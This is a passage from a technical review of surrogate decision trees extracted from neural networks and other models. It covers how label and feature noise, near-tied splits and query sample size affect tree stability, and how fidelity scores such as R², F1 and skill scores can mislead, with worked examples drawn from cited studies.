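*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) similarly distinguishes agreement with a network from agreement with the pattern in the data. In several of its tests, high-fidelity surrogates predicted the true outcomes less well than linear models trained directly on the data.

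Stopping training early does not always prevent a network from fitting wrong labels. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) describes the usual order, in which the network first learns useful patterns and memorisation gradually overtakes this learning on mislabelled examples. But *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that networks using the whole training set for every update fitted the wrong labels before the correct ones, mainly on arithmetic tasks but also on MNIST.

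Developers can also discourage memorisation during training. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tests a memorisation penalty on an image network whose training data had 10% wrong labels. With the penalty, the network fitted fewer of the wrong labels, and its accuracy on correctly labelled training images stayed high. A surrogate tree built later would therefore have cleaner outputs to learn from. The penalty doesn't help explain an existing network, because retraining would produce a different one.

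### Why scattered errors often cancel out

When a query sample contains memorised errors, the tree faces much the same problem as an ordinary tree trained on wrong labels. Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2016), in *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise*, studied two-class data in which every label has the same probability η of being wrong. If a node's share of class 1 is p, noise changes it to

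p(1 − 2η) + η.

In a large sample, flipping each binary label at random with probability η multiplies the Gini gain of every split by (1 − 2η)². With 30% noise, each gain shrinks to 16% of its original size, but the ranking of the splits stays the same, so the tree should choose the same splits as it would with correct labels. This result does not hold for entropy, another common impurity measure, although Ghosh and colleagues found that entropy usually led to the same split in practice.

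Each leaf also needs enough examples for the correct class to keep its majority. If a leaf's true labels are all the same, a formula in the paper gives the number of examples needed to keep the risk of a wrong majority below 5% as 38 when 30% of labels are wrong and 150 when 40% are wrong. In a test with 20,000 training examples, a minimum of 50 per leaf was enough to cope with 30% noise, but trees with very small leaves were not robust despite the large training set.

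On six real datasets, trees with at least 50 examples per leaf lost less than two percentage points of accuracy when 20% of the training labels were wrong. With 40% wrong, they lost about 6 to 18 points.

Label errors cancel out only if they are unrelated to the features. Suppose one branch of a bank records many good borrowers as defaulters. The network can learn to refuse applicants from that branch, and a surrogate tree may then show this as a rule. The tree would describe the network correctly, but a reader could mistake a recording error for a real difference in risk.

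Even scattered errors can make a tree harder to read. Brodley and Friedl (1999), in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, found that trees grew larger as the share of wrong labels increased, and that removing suspect examples before training made the trees substantially smaller. When a surrogate tree has a fixed size limit, splits that fit scattered errors take the place of more useful ones.

### Errors in feature values

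Wrong feature values can harm ordinary trees more than wrong labels do. Quinlan (1986) tested this in *Induction of Decision Trees* on 551 objects with 39 yes-or-no features. At a noise level of 5%, Quinlan replaced each value with a random one 5% of the time, so half of the replacements left a yes-or-no value unchanged.

| Noise level | Error rate, noise in the most sensitive feature | Error rate, noise in all features | Error rate, noise in the class |
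|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3% | 11.9% | 2.6% |
| 20% | 4.6% | 27.8% | 9.9% |
| 40% | 7.6% | 30.3% | 18.1% |

With 39 features, even 5% noise gives the average object about one wrong value. In the tests of feature noise, the objects the tree had to classify also contained new errors of the same kind, so the error rates include mistakes caused by these new errors.

A surrogate tree avoids much of this damage. If the query sample lists an applicant's income as 62,000 instead of 26,000, the network calculates its output for 62,000. The recorded input and output still correctly show how the network behaves, even though they misdescribe the applicant.

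Errors in the network's own training data are harder to avoid. Suppose borrowers with incomes above 23,000 repay and all others default, but many incomes in the records are slightly wrong. The network will probably learn a gradual rise in the chance of repayment around 23,000 instead of a sharp step. A faithful tree needs several splits to follow that rise, and a reader may mistake those splits for real differences between income groups.

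Noise can also return if the tree and the network receive different versions of a feature. Suppose the network uses exact incomes, and the tree uses incomes rounded to the nearest thousand. Applicants with incomes of 22,600 and 23,400 both have 23,000 in the tree's data, but the network may approve one and refuse the other. Trees that test image segments or named concepts can have the same problem, because one description may cover many different inputs to the network.

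### Irrelevant features and small nodes

An irrelevant feature has no effect on the network's output, but it can correlate with the output by chance. Strong chance correlations are more likely deep in the tree, where each node has fewer queries. If a sample of 1,000 queries divides evenly six times, each node has about 16, and the typical chance correlation between an irrelevant feature and the output rises from 0.03 at the root to about 0.26. Among 20 irrelevant features, the strongest would typically have a correlation of around 0.5, enough to outrank many features that the network uses.

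Trees can handle irrelevant features when there is enough data. Hall switched roughly 15% of the labels in the simulation described earlier, yet the relevant features still stood out in the surrogate tree. Tests near the root are the least affected because they use the most data. Hall also fitted LIME's linear surrogates to three individual predictions, and in one of them an irrelevant feature contributed most. The cause could have been LIME or the model itself.

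If a surrogate tree tests a suspicious feature, one can check whether the network uses it by changing only that feature in many inputs and running the network again. If the output never changes, the feature probably entered the tree by chance. If the output does change, the network uses the feature, even if it has nothing to do with the true outcome.

Quinlan's remedy was to let the tree split on a feature only if a chi-square test showed with high confidence that the feature was related to the class. With a 99% confidence level and 99 irrelevant features, the chance that at least one passes at any given node is still about 63%. The chi-square test would also usually reject both features of a balanced XOR.

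Looking several splits ahead can help a tree find XOR interactions, but it also means considering more combinations, some of which may fit by chance. Donick and Lera (2020), in *Uncovering Feature Interdependencies in High-Noise Environments with Stepwise Lookahead Decision Forests*, warn that less greedy trees have a higher risk of overfitting noisy data. They built trees by choosing three splits at a time, and forests of these trees did better than ordinary forests when the data contained XOR-like pairs of features and the signal was very weak.

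TREPAN and the method of Bastani and colleagues generate new queries at each node, which makes chance matches less likely. Irregularities in the network's function remain, and more queries can make them show up more clearly.

### Extreme inputs and extreme outputs

Extreme input values do little harm to a tree because the ways it can split the data depend only on the order of the values. If ten queries have x = 1 to 10, changing the last value from 10 to 1,000 leaves the same possible groupings. Only a threshold next to the extreme value can move. If the program puts thresholds halfway between neighbouring values, a split between the last two points moves from 9.5 to 504.5.

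Extreme outputs matter much more when the tree minimises squared error. Suppose the network's output is 0 for x = 1 to 5, 1 for x = 6 to 9, and 20 for x = 10.

| First split | Remaining squared error | R² |
|---|---|---|
| None | 346.4 | 0 |
| At 5.5 | 288.8 | 0.17 |
| At 9.5 | 2.2 | 0.99 |

The tree's first split isolates the last point. With only two leaves, the tree explains 99% of the variance but misses the output's rise from 0 to 1 between x = 5 and x = 6. A second split would capture this rise, but several extreme outputs could use up all the splits in a small tree.

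In this example, the first split would isolate any output above about 2.7, not only one as high as 20. Minimising absolute error raises that limit to 5, so the tree would still split off an output of 20.

Hard labels remove the problem. If every output above 0.5 belongs to class 1, the last point counts no more than any other in its class, and a split at 5.5 separates the classes perfectly. But the tree no longer shows that the network outputs 20 for one input and 1 for its neighbours, which could be important if the output is a price or a dose.

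Extraction methods can create extreme outputs by generating queries far from the training data. For example, drawing features independently can combine an age of 20 with 40 years of work experience. Many networks use units whose output is 0 below some point and increases linearly above it. In any direction away from the training data, the output of such a network eventually changes at a constant rate, so it can reach values that never occur for real inputs. The tree may then use its first splits on these queries.

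Hall similarly warns that LIME's generated samples can contain many unrealistic inputs that distort the baseline of the explanation. Using probabilities instead of log-odds limits the effect, because log-odds of 5 and 20 correspond to probabilities that differ by less than 0.01.

Trees that minimise squared error also tend to split off a few points at the edge of a node, even when no output is extreme. Torgo (2001), in *A study on end-cut preference in least squares regression trees*, notes that experts in the subject usually find such splits counter-intuitive. Zhang and Luo (2025), in *Stabilizing the Splits through Minimax Decision Trees*, explain that the average of a few outputs varies more by chance than the average of many. Because the tree tries many thresholds, one near the edge often seems to give a large gain. In a surrogate tree, the network's outputs have no random errors, so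 this chance variation comes from features that the tree hasn't yet tested.

Zhang and Luo propose choosing the split that minimises the larger of the two branches' squared errors, instead of their sum. On noisy samples from a wave-shaped curve, this cut the average test error of trees of depth five from 0.40 to 0.20. In the ten-point example, however, the new rule would still split off the last point first, because the larger error is 2.2 for the split at 9.5 and 288.8 for the split at 5.5.

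### Smoothing away small irregularities

A network's boundary between classes can have small bumps and pockets, some of them due to memorised labels. Jiménez and Pujol (2026), in *Smoothing the Black-Box*, reduce the influence of these irregularities by changing what the copy learns. They replace each hard label, −1 or +1, with

label × distance^α,

where the distance is from the query to the nearest point that the model puts in the other class. They estimate it by running the model on clouds of nearby points. With α = 0, the target is the ordinary hard label, and with α = 1 it is the full signed distance.

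In a pocket of class −1 with a radius of 0.05, every signed distance lies between −0.05 and 0. A copy that predicts 0.02 there gets the class wrong, but its squared error is less than 0.005. With hard labels, predicting +1 instead of −1 gives a squared error of 4. Training on signed distances therefore penalizes the copy much less for missing the pocket.

Jiménez and Pujol copied random forests, boosted trees and neural networks on six datasets, using a million generated queries. The table gives the average change in error compared with copies trained on hard labels, so a negative number is an improvement.

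| Copy | Disagreement with the original model, α = 1 | Disagreement with the original model, best α | Error on true labels, best α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | +3.8% | −4.2% | −12.4% |
| Medium neural network | +7.7% | −1.6% | −15.1% |
| Large neural network | +6.0% | −4.1% | −19.9% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | +59.8% | +14.2% | −5.2% |

These are relative changes, so if disagreement started at 5%, an increase of 59.8% would bring it to about 8%. All the copies became more accurate with the best α, but only the neural networks also became more faithful. Jiménez and Pujol suggest that boosted trees are less able to fit a smooth target.

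Smooth targets are a problem for trees. Suppose x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the network's class changes at x = 0.1. With hard labels, one split at 0.1 copies the network perfectly. With signed distances as targets, the tree has to fit the straight line x − 0.1, and the best single split is at 0.5. The average target is 0.15 on the left and 0.65 on the right, so both leaves predict the positive class and the tree is wrong for 10% of inputs. Jiménez and Pujol cap the distances, which flattens the line far from the boundary, but the tree still has to fit a slope near it.

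The tree-based copies in the study were large ensembles. A single small tree would probably do worse, since it has far fewer steps to approximate a slope. Smoothing has another drawback when the tree is meant to explain the network, because the pockets it removes may be the mistakes an auditor is looking for.

### What pruning, larger leaves and robust losses cost

The usual ways to protect a tree from noise all leave out patterns that have little support in the data. In a surrogate tree, some of these patterns are chance matches with irrelevant features, but others reflect how the network actually behaves, and leaving those out lowers fidelity.

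The simplest protection is a minimum number of queries per leaf. Suppose the sample has 1,000 queries, each leaf needs at least 50, and the network rejects a pocket of 20 applicants surrounded by many approvals. A leaf that contains the pocket must also contain at least 30 approvals, so it predicts approval. The pocket disappears from the tree, but fidelity falls by only two percentage points. The extractor isn't limited to a fixed dataset, so it can draw 10,000 queries instead. The pocket then contains about 200, enough for its own leaf.

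Another rule stops splitting when the best available split lowers impurity by less than a set amount. Xu, Cai and Tan (2026), in *On Stopping Rules and Spatial Adaptation for CART*, show that random variation in the measured decrease is about the same size in every node if the measure gives less weight to nodes with fewer examples. A single threshold can therefore screen out chance splits throughout the tree. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, this rule makes leaves small where the output changes quickly and large where it changes slowly. A single minimum leaf size cannot suit both kinds of region.

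One of those conditions is that every node has a single split that removes a reasonable share of the remaining variation. XOR violates it, so the rule would usually stop the tree at the root. The rule would not help with the ten-point example either, because splitting off the extreme output gives by far the largest gain.

Pruning removes branches from a large tree when they do not improve its predictions enough, often judged on separate examples. If the network labels those examples, pruning mainly removes splits that arose by chance and keeps branches that reproduce the network's systematic mistakes. If the labels are the true outcomes, pruning can remove those branches too, which makes the tree more accurate but less faithful to the network.

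Robust losses change how the tree measures its errors. Wilton and Ye (2023), in *Robust Loss Functions for Training Decision Trees with Noisy Labels*, study what they call conservative losses. With these, a node stops splitting if no available split would change the majority class on either side. In their experiments, stopping early tended to keep trees from fitting the noise when many labels were wrong, but sometimes made them miss real patterns when few were. They also propose a loss with an adjustable setting for different amounts of noise.

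Because a network's outputs have no random errors, extracting a tree is usually closer to the case with few wrong labels. A conservative loss can then miss even a simple interaction. Suppose the network outputs 1 only when three features are all on, and each feature is independently on half the time. Only one input in eight has output 1. After a split on any feature, the majority output is still 0 on both sides, so the tree stops at the root and always predicts 0. This tree agrees with the network on 87.5% of inputs but doesn't show that any feature matters. Greedy splitting with the Gini index finds an exact tree with four leaves.

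## Why one network can yield different trees

Extracting a tree from the same model twice, with the same settings, often gives two different trees. In one experiment described below, 100 extractions from a single model gave 100 different trees.

Some of this variation is harmless, because trees can differ in structure (which features they test, in what order and at what thresholds) and still make the same predictions. A new query sample can change the tree even when the network stays the same. Retraining the network, however, changes the function that the tree has to copy, so a different tree may be the right result. Structural stability is how often refitting the tree on a fresh query sample, with the network unchanged, gives the same splits.

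The program that grows the tree can also add variation by breaking ties at random. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (2019) removes this variation by fixing the program's random seed. The program then breaks ties the same way every time, although the choice is still arbitrary.

### Nearly tied splits

Suppose a network approves a loan if the applicant has either a steady job and savings, or a guarantor and a clean payment record. The four conditions are independent, and half of all applicants meet each one, except that 51% have savings. The surrogate tree is allowed three leaves.

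A split on steady job lowers the Gini index by 0.0732, and a split on guarantor lowers it by 0.0694. With unlimited queries, greedy splitting would therefore start with steady job and then split on savings, and the finished tree would approve applicants who have both. But the gap of 0.0038 is small compared with the chance variation in a sample of 1,000 queries, and guarantor has the larger measured reduction in about 41% of such samples. If guarantor becomes the root, the best next split is on the payment record, and the finished tree approves applicants with a guarantor and a clean record.

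These two trees share no features. Each agrees with the network on about 81% of applicants, so their fidelity scores are almost the same, yet they disagree with each other on about 38%. With seven leaves, a tree grown from either root would match the network exactly, so the two trees would make the same predictions even though they would still look different.

Changes near the top of a tree also affect the nodes below. Lu and Lee (2022), in *Distillation Decision Tree*, point out that even a small shift in the root's threshold changes which queries reach each branch. These differences can grow from level to level until a lower node tests a different feature.

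### Different trees with the same behaviour

The simplest case is a network that outputs 1 only when features A and B are both on. One tree tests A first and, if A is on, tests B. Another tests B first and, if B is on, tests A. Both have three leaves and copy the network perfectly. If each feature is on half the time, the two possible root splits have the same gain, so which tree the procedure returns depends on chance, however many queries it uses.

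McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, use this example to show how the order of tests can mislead. A common measure of a feature's importance adds up the reductions in the Gini index from all the splits on that feature. In the tree that starts with A, the split on A lowers the index by 0.125, from 0.375 to 0.25, and the split on B removes the remaining 0.25. B therefore scores twice as high as A, and the ranking reverses by the same factor in the other tree. A reader who assumes that the top feature matters most would rank the features the opposite way in each tree. All of these rankings are wrong, because the rule treats A and B alike.

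McTavish and colleagues also counted how many near-optimal trees of depth three compute the same function. They trained these trees on true labels, not on a network's outputs. The middle column leaves out trees with a pointless last split, where both leaves make the same prediction.

| Dataset | Near-optimal trees | Without pointless splits | Different functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 12,785 | 3,913 | 2,135 |
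| Coupons | 666 | 136 | 55 |
| Wine quality | 6,936 | 2,341 | 1,409 |
| Breast cancer | 24,052 | 11,990 | 4,657 |

Much of the variety is therefore only apparent, but on three of the four datasets, well over a thousand trees that behave differently are almost equally good.

McTavish and colleagues remove the apparent variety by rewriting each tree as a minimal logical formula, which turns both trees in the example into "A and B". *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) describes a fast check that needs no formula. It compares each path in one tree with every path in the other that ends in a different prediction. If no input could follow both paths in any of these pairs, the trees always agree. Two trees with income thresholds of 23,000 and 23,100 would fail this check, even though they give nearly all applicants the same prediction.

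Equivalent orderings also appear in real extractions. *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (Zhou, Xu and Hooker, 2022) extracted a depth-three tree 100 times from one random forest that predicts whether a breast lump seen on a mammogram is malignant, using 1,000 new queries each time. Two tree structures, found in 44% and 20% of the runs, tested first for an irregular shape and then for a well-defined margin. Two others, found in 18% and 9%, made these tests in the reverse order.

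The last tests on each path show that the 44% and 18% trees divide patients into the same eight groups as each other, as do the 20% and 9% trees. Within each pair, the choice of root therefore does not affect the grouping, even though it looks like the most important difference. The two pairs differ only in one branch, where the last test is for an age of 30 to 45 in one pair and 45 to 60 in the other.

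### How many queries a split needs

If one split is even slightly better than the others, enough queries to the network will identify it. In *Approximation Trees*, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) calculate how many queries are needed before a fresh sample would probably lead to the same split.

The analysis starts with the share of each class in each branch. These shares are averages over the queries, so in a large sample they are approximately normally distributed. The Gini index is a smooth function of the shares and is almost linear over small ranges, so the measured gap between two splits' gains is approximately normal too. Its mean is the true gap, and its variance is s²/n, where n is the number of queries and s is the standard deviation of one query's contribution to the gap.

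Suppose the first sample gives a gap of d in favour of one split. A fresh sample of the same size would give a slightly different gap, d*. Both gaps vary around the same true value with variance s²/n, so their difference has variance 2s²/n. Given only the first sample, d* is therefore approximately normal, with mean d and standard deviation s√(2/n).

The fresh sample reverses the choice if d* is below 0. Let z be the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. The risk of a reversal is below α if

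d > z·s·√(2/n).

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives

n > 2·z²·s²/d².

For a 10% risk, z is 1.28. If s is 0.3 and the gap is 0.01, the node needs 2 × 1.28² × 0.3²/0.01², or about 3,000 queries. If the gap is 0.001, it needs about 300,000, because a gap ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many queries. In the loan example, where the gap is 0.0038 and s is about 0.54, separating steady job from guarantor takes about 67,000 queries.

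When the gap is exactly 0, as with A and B, no number of queries is enough to settle the split. Lu and Lee call this split oscillation, because the tree keeps switching between equally good splits as the sample grows. They prove that the tree settles on a split if there is a single best one. They also distinguish the stability of the feature from the stability of its threshold. For a feature spread evenly between 0 and 1, their formula places the best threshold within 0.0015 of the measured one, with 95% confidence, after 1,000 queries. The formula assumes that the other features have been averaged out, but in a real query sample they still affect the output, so thresholds probably vary more.

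### Growing the sample until the split settles

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker use this calculation to grow trees. At each node, their method generates queries by adding small random changes to real records that reach the node. It takes possible thresholds from the original training data, so the candidate splits don't depend on the queries.

The method then compares the best split with every rival and adds up each rival's risk of winning in a fresh sample. Twenty rivals with a risk of 1% each would give a total of 20%. The method drops rivals that are far behind so that they don't inflate the total. If the total is still above the chosen level, it generates more queries. Suppose there is one serious rival and the first 1,000 queries give a gap of 0.01 with s = 0.3. The risk of a reversal is then about 23%, and the formula gives a required sample size of about 3,000. The measured gap changes as queries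 come in, so this can take several rounds. If the sample reaches a preset cap, the method accepts whichever split is ahead.

The chosen risk of change applies to each split, not to the whole tree. A tree with six layers can have 31 splits. If each independently had a 5% risk of changing, the whole tree would stay the same only about 20% of the time.

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker first tested the method on simulated data with five features, where the true pattern was almost a tree. They trained one random forest and extracted a five-layer tree from it 100 times. The tree's structure varied between runs with caps of 10,000 and 100,000 queries per node, but all 100 runs gave the same structure with a cap of a million. The trees' agreement with the forest averaged about 95%, and raising the cap did not change it significantly.

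They then used eight real datasets, with six-layer trees and a cap of 500,000 queries per node. A baseline method drew a single sample, nine times the size of the training data, and used it for the whole tree. Both methods extracted 100 trees from the same forest.

| Dataset | Baseline: different trees | Baseline: runs with the commonest tree | New method: different trees | New method: runs with the commonest tree |
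|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression questionnaire | 100 | 1 | 6 | 86 |
| Climate model failures | 100 | 1 | 4 | 86 |
| Breast cancer | 99 | 2 | 6 | 69 |
| Fetal heart traces | 100 | 1 | 9 | 68 |
| White wine | 100 | 1 | 25 | 30 |
| Abalone | 93 | 4 | 14 | 26 |
| Red wine | 100 | 1 | 26 | 18 |
| Cars | 70 | 7 | 41 | 13 |

The depression data cover 836 patients who answered 88 questions. With so many possible splits, some nodes needed the full 500,000 queries, and Zhou, Zhou and Hooker suspect that the best splits there were practically indistinguishable.

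The counts treat two trees as different if even one threshold differs, so they overstate how different the trees would look to a reader. The improvement over the baseline is still large. But on the red wine and car data, the most common tree appeared in fewer than one run in five, so one extracted tree would still be a poor predictor of the next.

### From random forests to neural networks

The test for choosing a split uses only the model's outputs, so it works for a neural network as well as a forest. The rule for when to stop splitting is harder to transfer, because it requires an estimate of how uncertain each prediction is. The method stops splitting a node when the differences between the forest's predictions there could plausibly be due to limited training data alone. Statistical theory provides the uncertainty estimate for random forests, but Zhou, Zhou and Hooker knew of few similar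 results for other models.

*Approximation trees* (Zhou, Zhou and Hooker, 2024), the journal version of their work, adds a small test with a neural network that had one hidden layer of five units and classified breast-cancer data. It reports that raising the cap from 5,000 to 50,000 queries again made the tree's top four layers more reproducible. The baseline was slightly more stable than it had been with a forest, apparently because the network's probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1. These results are encouraging, but the task was easy and the network tiny. None of these studies tested a network with many layers and hundreds of useful features, which would probably produce more near-ties.

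The journal version also considers keeping the tree the same by always running the network on the original training inputs. The tree would still depend on that sample of inputs, and a different sample could give a different tree. In two simulations that drew new inputs 100 times, ordinary trees trained directly on the inputs varied more and were less faithful to the model than trees grown on queries generated around those inputs.

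Zhou, Xu and Hooker compare whole trees instead of single splits. They generate 100 candidate trees, each from its own query sample, and group those that test the same features in the same places. They then compare the best tree from each group on new queries and enlarge the sample until the top-ranked tree is unlikely to change. The sample-size formula is the same, except that d is now the gap between two trees' average errors. In their tests, they used trees of depth three and capped the number of queries at 100,000.

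| Dataset | Commonest tree, fixed sample of 1,000 | Commonest tree, 2018 method | Commonest tree, whole-tree method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 44% | 80% | 100% |
| Breast cancer | 11% | 14% | 94% |

The 2018 method did much worse on breast cancer here than in its own paper, where the most common tree appeared in 69 of 100 runs. The lower cap may be part of the reason. Near-ties are also likely in these data, because the features include the radius, perimeter and area of cell nuclei, which measure almost the same thing. Zhou, Xu and Hooker suspect that choosing splits one after another also makes a tree less stable, because each choice depends on the ones before it.

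Their method fails for larger trees. At a depth of seven, it added no apparent stability on the breast-cancer data, because too many different trees performed almost equally well. Stability also depends on how the queries are generated. Drawing each feature separately made depth-three trees more stable, because the queries covered more unusual combinations of feature values on which the candidate trees differed. But those combinations may rarely occur in practice, so they are a questionable reason to prefer one tree.

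Lu and Lee repeat each split near the top of the tree about 100 times with fresh queries and keep the most common result. This takes a lot of computation, so they do it only for the splits that people will read and grow the rest of the tree as usual. In a simulation with two features and a random forest, eight of the nine readable splits used the same feature every time, and the ninth did so 97% of the time.

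The choice of tree algorithm also affects stability. Herbinger and colleagues compared four algorithms that put formulas in the leaves. SLIM and GUIDE fitted well in most simulations but were often less stable than MOB and CTree, and in some settings the size of their trees varied greatly from run to run.

### When the network itself changes

Querying a network more times cannot remove the variation in trees that comes from retraining it. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker left open whether a model trained on a different sample would lead to a different tree. Zhou, Xu and Hooker note that only more training data can reduce this uncertainty, and that measuring it by retraining the model many times may require too many resources. Errors in the original data can add to the uncertainty.

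The random seed used in training can change a network even when the data are identical. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) reports that, on average, 40% to 60% of the units that explanations ranked most important differed between seeds. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) compares two networks that predict acute kidney injury from health records and differ only in their seeds. When the researchers shifted the time of day in the records and changed the laboratory tests, both networks reversed some decisions, but largely for different patients and times.

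Neither study extracted trees, but the kidney study suggests that a tree could vary more when the extractor generates unusual queries, because networks trained on the same data may differ most on inputs unlike that data.

The explanation can also change even when the predictions stay the same. To isolate this effect, *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) describes training 200 copies of a language model with different seeds, keeping those with similar accuracy, and comparing explanations only for texts that all of them classify the same way. The same precaution would make sense for trees, because otherwise a different tree might just reflect different predictions.

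Lu and Lee show how the choice of model can change the extracted tree. They extracted trees from a random forest and a support vector machine, both trained on Boston house prices. Residents' social status and the number of rooms were important features in both trees, but the third was air pollution for the forest and crime for the support vector machine.

Lu and Lee regard both explanations as valid and suggest that an estate agent could use whichever suits a client's concerns. Each explanation may describe its own model correctly, but a client who asks what drives house prices would get an answer that depends on which model the agent picked. Choosing the model to suit the client makes that answer less trustworthy. Trees from other models are irrelevant to someone auditing a single deployed network.

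### Replacing a model and explaining it

Structural stability matters more when a tree explains a model than when it replaces one, a distinction drawn by Zhou, Zhou and Hooker. Their depression tree uses at most five of the 88 questions and agrees with the forest about 90% of the time. If a clinic used the tree in place of the forest, the path through the tree would be the actual reason for each result, even if the questions had been chosen partly by chance. But if the clinic kept the forest and used the tree to explain it, a question that appeared by chance would suggest something false about the forest.

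The distinction is sound, but chance can also matter when a tree replaces the model. Two trees that each agree with a model on 90% of patients can disagree with each other on up to 20% of them. A patient's result could then depend on which query sample the developers happened to draw. Chance differences in a replacement tree's structure are harmless only if the alternative trees would make nearly the same decisions.

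Stability is useful in an explanation but not enough. In the loan example, a large enough query sample would nearly always produce the same tree, which approves applicants with a steady job and savings. That tree would never show that the network also approves applicants with a guarantor and a clean record. With smaller samples the trees vary more, so a reader who extracts several might notice both routes to approval.

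A surrogate can also be stable because it is too rigid to change with the queries. A tree with no splits, for example, always has the same structure. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos write that near-perfect stability in LIME's variants is "often a byproduct of the surrogate's inflexibility". On their California housing data, the linear surrogate had a stability of 0.999 out of 1 despite its low fidelity.

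## What a fidelity score measures and what it leaves out

A tree may disagree with the network even if every extraction produces the same tree, so researchers usually also report a fidelity score. The score averages the tree's agreement with the network over a population of inputs, called the evaluation distribution. These inputs might be real patients, last year's loan applications or program-generated data. The same tree can score well on one population and badly on another.

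### Three ways to score agreement

For hard labels, fidelity is the share of inputs on which the tree and the network choose the same class. For soft outputs, let f(x) be the network's output for input x and g(x) the tree's. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measures disagreement by the average squared difference,

D = average of (g(x) − f(x))²,

taken over the evaluation distribution. A perfect copy has a D of 0. R² compares D with how much the network's output varies over the same inputs:

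R² = 1 − D / (variance of f(x)).

A perfect copy has an R² of 1, and a tree that always gives the network's average output has an R² of 0.

The three scores can differ widely for the same tree. Suppose a network gives half of all applicants a 0.51 probability of approval and the other half 0.99, and approves anyone at 0.5 or above. A tree with a single leaf outputs 0.75 for everyone. Both approve everyone, so the tree's hard-label fidelity is 100%. Its average squared difference is 0.24² ≈ 0.058, the same as the variance of the network's output, so its R² is 0.

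The opposite can happen when many outputs lie near the cut-off. Suppose the network outputs 0.48 for 40% of applicants, 0.52 for another 40% and 1 for the rest. A two-leaf tree that outputs 1 for the last group and 0.5 for everyone else has an R² of 0.99. But it approves the applicants at 0.48, whom the network refuses, so it matches only 60% of the network's decisions.

Burger also interprets the squared difference using the Brier score, which rates a forecast by the squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Suppose the network predicts a probability of 0.8, the tree predicts 0.6, and the event happens 80% of the time. The network's expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, and the tree's is 0.8 × 0.4² + 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.20. The difference is 0.04, or (0.8 − 0.6)². So if the network's probabilities are right, which they may not be, D is the extra expected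 penalty for using the tree in place of the network.

### Base rates and reference predictors

A tree can easily achieve high fidelity to a network that nearly always gives the same answer. If a network refuses 95% of loan applicants, a tree with one leaf that refuses everyone has a fidelity of 95%, although it contains no information about who gets a loan. A tree with a fidelity of 96% improves on that by only one percentage point out of a possible five.

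The 96% figure also doesn't indicate what kind of mistakes the tree makes. The table shows three trees for 1,000 applicants, 50 of whom the network approves.

| Tree | Network's approvals that the tree finds | Approvals that the network refused | Agreement | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everyone | 0 | 0 | 95% | 0 |
| Cautious | 10 | 0 | 96% | 0.33 |
| Generous | 50 | 40 | 96% | 0.71 |

The cautious tree misses four fifths of the approvals, and nearly half of the generous tree's approvals are wrong. F1 gives the two trees different scores, which is a reason to prefer it when one class is much rarer than the other. Bastani and colleagues used it for their diabetes data, in which 11.8% of patients had the disease. But F1 depends on which class counts as positive. If refusals count as positive, the tree that refuses everyone has an F1 of 0.97.

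A more general remedy is to compare the tree with a simple reference predictor on the same inputs. Burger calls the result Target-Model Skill:

skill = 1 − (tree's disagreement) / (reference's disagreement).

A skill of 1 means the tree copies the network perfectly, 0 means it does no better than the reference, and a negative value means it does worse. Burger defines skill for squared differences, but the same calculation works for hard labels. If the reference is to refuse everyone, the tree that scores 96% has a skill of 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. R² is also a skill score, with the network's average output as the reference.

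R² compares a tree's error with that of a constant prediction, which is the easiest reference to beat. Suppose a tree has an R² of 0.94 and a linear formula fitted to the same network has 0.92. The tree's skill relative to the formula, meaning the share of the formula's squared error that it removes, is 1 − 0.06/0.08 = 0.25. This is the relevant figure for a reader who wants to know whether the tree's thresholds and interactions are real features of the network, because the formula has neither and does almost as well.

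### Why an average can mislead about a region

If one divides the inputs into separate regions, the overall squared difference is the average of the regions' squared differences, weighted by each region's share of the inputs. The same holds for agreement on hard labels. Suppose 2% of applicants are self-employed, and a tree agrees with the network on 40% of them and on 99% of everyone else. Its overall fidelity is 0.02 × 40% + 0.98 × 99% = 97.8%, a figure that would badly mislead a self-employed applicant who relied on it.

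Burger measured this effect on a network with two hidden layers that separates two interlocking crescents of points. Burger picked 50 inputs on the network's class boundary, where its probability was between 0.49 and 0.51. Around each input, Burger generated 3,000 points from a bell-shaped distribution, fitted a logistic regression to the network's classes for those points, and scored it on 4,500 new points from the same distribution. The reference for the skill score was a constant prediction equal to the network's average probability over the 3,000 fitting points.

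| Distance from the explained input | Share of points | Squared difference | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.79 |
| All points | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.74 |

Near the explained inputs, the squared difference between the surrogate and the network was 0.1094, about twice the overall figure. This corresponds to a typical error of 0.33 in a probability, which is large for an explanation of that input. The overall figure was lower because fewer than one point in twenty was close to the explained inputs. Fitting the surrogate to the network's probabilities instead of its classes made almost no difference near those inputs, where the squared difference was 0.1093.

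All 50 inputs were on the class boundary, so the experiment doesn't show that surrogates usually do worst near the input they explain. The cloud was also wide compared with the crescents. As Poyiadzi and colleagues argue, a surrogate can reach high fidelity more easily in a smaller region, so fitting the surrogates to a narrower cloud would probably have helped. Burger's surrogates were logistic regressions, not trees, but the weighted average works the same way for any surrogate.

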